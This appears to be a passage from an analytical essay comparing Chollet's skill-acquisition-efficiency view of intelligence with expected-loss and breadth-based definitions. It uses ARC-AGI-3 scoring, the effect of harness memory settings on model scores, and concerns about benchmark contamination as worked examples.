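Chollet's idea of difficulty assumes that the shortest rule that fits past cases may fail on future ones. In his example, a learner sees that the number −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The short rule "true above zero" fits both, but it fails if −0.1 is "true". A longer program could store both numbers and give each new number the label of the nearer one. It would get −0.1 right, because that is 0.25 away from the true case and 0.65 away from the false one. But if −0.1 were "false", the short rule would be right and the longer program wrong. The example therefore shows that a short rule can fail, but not that longer rules are generally better.

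In *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (2023), Michael Timothy Bennett recommends choosing the weakest hypothesis that fits the examples instead of the shortest. A hypothesis is weaker if it is compatible with more possible cases. Bennett proved that if all tasks are equally likely, no other criterion does at least as well on every task and better on some. In his experiments with binary arithmetic, the weakest hypotheses generalised between 1.1 and 5 times as often as the shortest.

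This is evidence that compression and generalisation are not the same thing. But binary arithmetic is a narrow test, and the proof depends on giving every task the same weight, which is itself a choice of prior.

### Is this a rival to expected loss?

Much of Chollet's measure can be rewritten as expected loss. Suppose two agents both learn to open the correct door every time, one after 2 mistakes and the other after 20. Their final losses are both 0, but their total losses are 2 and 20, so counting every loss from the first attempt penalises slow learning. An examiner could also penalise the use of data. If each unit of experience adds 0.5 to the loss, system A has a loss of 0.2 and system B has 0.5, which ranks them in the same order as Chollet's measure.

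However, adding a penalty for information to the loss can rank systems differently from dividing skill by the information used. Suppose system X reaches a skill of 1 with 1 unit of information, and system Y reaches a skill of 0.5 with 0.4 units. If the task is equally difficult for both, dividing gives 1 for X and 1.25 for Y, so Y ranks higher despite reaching half the skill. If we define loss as 1 minus skill and add the penalty, X ranks higher unless the penalty is more than about 0.83 per unit. Chollet largely avoids this problem by advising examiners to compare systems at a fixed level of skill that all of them can reach.

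Expected loss and Chollet's formula differ more in how they treat the stored solution. If we add 0.5 to the loss for each unit of priors as well as experience, A has a loss of 0.3, while B and C both have 0.6. Under Chollet's formula, B still scores 0.6 and C scores 0, because generalisation difficulty depends on what each system started with. The same task can therefore count for one system and not for another. An ordinary expected loss cannot reproduce this because it uses the same weights for every agent.

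Suppose an engineer copies A's memory into a new machine after A has finished training. The copy starts with the whole solution, so it scores 0 on this task, although from then on it behaves exactly as A does. An examiner can tell them apart only by knowing their histories. Block similarly argued that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it came about. But A and its copy would score the same on a task new to both, so measuring loss only on unfamiliar tasks removes much of the disagreement between the two approaches.

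The distinction between skill and intelligence also depends on where one task ends and another begins. Chollet counts the ability to adapt within a task as part of a skill program. A program that can learn any board game from its rules is therefore only a skill program if "board games" is a single task, but an intelligent system if chess and Go are separate tasks. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but questions whether everything people mean by the word reduces to it.

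Chollet says that his formula is meant to be useful and is not the one true definition. He considers human intelligence itself highly specialised, so he would measure generality only over the tasks that matter to people. He rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to rate all agents on a single absolute scale.

### How ARC-AGI-3 charges for experience

Chollet's formula uses Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can calculate, so nobody can apply it exactly. He instead designed a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now called ARC-AGI-1), meant to hold priors and experience fixed. Each puzzle comes with about three solved examples. A solver should need only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist and that agents have goals, along with small numbers and simple geometry.

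The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released an interactive version in March 2026. According to its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to work out both. The foundation keeps 110 of the 135 small games private.

The paper states that humans can solve every game, but this describes people as a group, and an average person might not complete all 135. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them had completed.

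For each level that a system completes, its score is

(human actions ÷ the system's actions)².

The human figure comes from a better-than-average player among those who finished the level. If that person needed 10 actions, a system that needs 20 scores 25% and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. A system can earn a small bonus for beating the human figure, but its score for a game cannot exceed the weighted share of levels it completes.

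If we define loss as 1 minus this score, ARC-AGI-3 measures expected loss over unfamiliar tasks, with a penalty for experience. The penalty can outweigh the benefit of completing more levels. In a game with five levels, a system that completes all of them with twice as many actions as the human scores 25%, while one that matches the human on the first three levels and completes no others scores 40%.

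*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that only actions in the game count, not reasoning time or computation. A system could therefore try thousands of moves in its own simulation, and only the moves it makes in the game would count.

### From below 1% to nearly 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a best score of 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. That score was measured against the second-best of ten human players. The April version of the foundation's paper uses an easier human baseline and puts Claude Opus 4.6 first, with 0.50%. The next models analysed did no better, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Scores then rose quickly from July.

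| Model | Month in 2026 | Score | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | Official |
| GPT-5.5 | Before July | 0.43% | Official |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | Official |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | Official |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | Standard harness |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 99.9% | Provider Adapter harness |

A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and determines what it can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness lets every model choose which notes to keep. The Provider Adapter harness instead uses the developer's memory features, which for Astra preserve its hidden reasoning between turns and condense long histories.

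OpenAI had objected to the earlier test conditions in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each action. No frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level of one game, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

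GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one kind of memory and 99.9% with another, so expected loss depends on both the model and its memory. If memory is part of the agent, the higher score is the fair one. If memory is one of the constraints, all agents should have the same kind, as they do under the Standard harness. ARC Prize reports both scores but believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions.

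By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed scores of 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. The same table lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, so these scores are comparable with Astra's 99.9%, not its 62.7%.

These systems do not succeed just by trying everything. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had wrongly expected machines to keep needing more actions than people even after they learned to finish the games.

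Astra is more efficient than people by number of actions, but much less efficient by cost. That run of Astra cost $17,332, or about $315 for each of the 55 games, while a human participant earned about $18 for attempting and completing a game. Chollet had mentioned computation, time, energy and risk as other resources that a definition could include.

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, but the games have fixed rules, clear goals and no element of chance. A perfect score is good evidence that a system can learn games of this kind from a few interactions, but weaker evidence about tasks with open-ended goals or uncertain results.

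### Practice before the test

The score counts a system's actions during the game but not what it learned before the game began. A model's developers could create many similar games and train it on them. In Chollet's terms, the model would then start with more priors and need to generalise less on the test.

The ARC Prize Foundation believes something like this happened with its earlier puzzles, whether or not anyone intended it. The foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or which colours the numbers stood for. The model's reasoning still used the correct colours, which suggests that its training data included many ARC puzzles. Developers can also have a model invent and solve puzzles, check the answers and train on the results, which could produce millions of examples.

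Some indirect evidence suggests that Opus 5 had specialised practice for ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares its result with its score on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, but his test cannot show what data Anthropic used.

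Human players also have experience that the score does not count, including years of handling objects and perhaps playing video games. Counting only the actions in a game is therefore a fair way to measure how quickly each player can learn something new, given their current abilities. It does not measure how efficiently they acquired those abilities, which Chollet's full formula would include.

A harness can contain skill too. The ARC Prize Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses for three of its public games, then tested the harnesses on the other public games. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of one game and 0% on another. The researchers' strategies reduced the loss only on the kind of game they suited.

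Broad success with one kind of puzzle may not carry over to another. GPT-5.6 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 92.5% on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, but only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI showed that the harness caused part of this gap, but ARC-AGI-3's interactive games also required exploration, which the earlier puzzles did not. Measuring loss only on the earlier puzzles would therefore have revealed little about the ability to explore.

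### Average loss and breadth

Some researchers define general intelligence by the range of a system's abilities instead of by how quickly it learns. Hendrycks and colleagues' *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory from psychology to divide cognition into abilities and tests an AI on each. It then combines the results into a score from 0% to 100%, where only 100% counts as AGI.

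This approach requires breadth, which a low average loss does not. Suppose one system scores 100% on three abilities and 0% on long-term memory, while another scores 75% on all four. Both have an average loss of 25%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes a "jagged" profile like the first system's in the AI systems of 2024 and 2025, which were strong on knowledge but weak at storing new long-term memories. Such a system could have a low expected loss on many tasks and still fail at any job that required it to remember new information for longer than it could.

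However, a wide profile of skills does not show how a system acquired them. A person and a system trained separately on every ability could have the same profile, but Chollet would consider them equally intelligent only if they had learned equally efficiently. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* also points out an ambiguity in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which leaves out the ability to act independently but does not specify whether a system qualifies if it performs well only when someone prompts it.

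*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have mostly debated general intelligence without reference to psychology's concept of it. Psychologists infer a general factor, called *g*, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. This tendency is a pattern across many people, so one system's average score cannot reveal it.

In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021), José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed a way to measure a single system's generality separately from its capability. On their account, a perfectly general agent solves every task up to some level of difficulty and none beyond it, so even a weak agent can be general.

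For example, suppose there are eight tasks, two at each of four levels of difficulty. One agent solves both tasks at the two easier levels and nothing else. Another solves one task at every level. Each agent solves four of the eight tasks, so both have an expected loss of 0.5. The first is perfectly general within its limits. The second can do some very hard things but fails at some of the easiest, as a specialist might.

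Distinguishing general intelligence from skill depends on a scale of difficulty that does not favour one kind of agent. Multiplying large numbers is hard for a person and easy for a calculator, while recognising a face is easy for most people and was hard for computers for decades. If an examiner ranks tasks by how hard people find them, a machine with different strengths will tend to look like a specialist.
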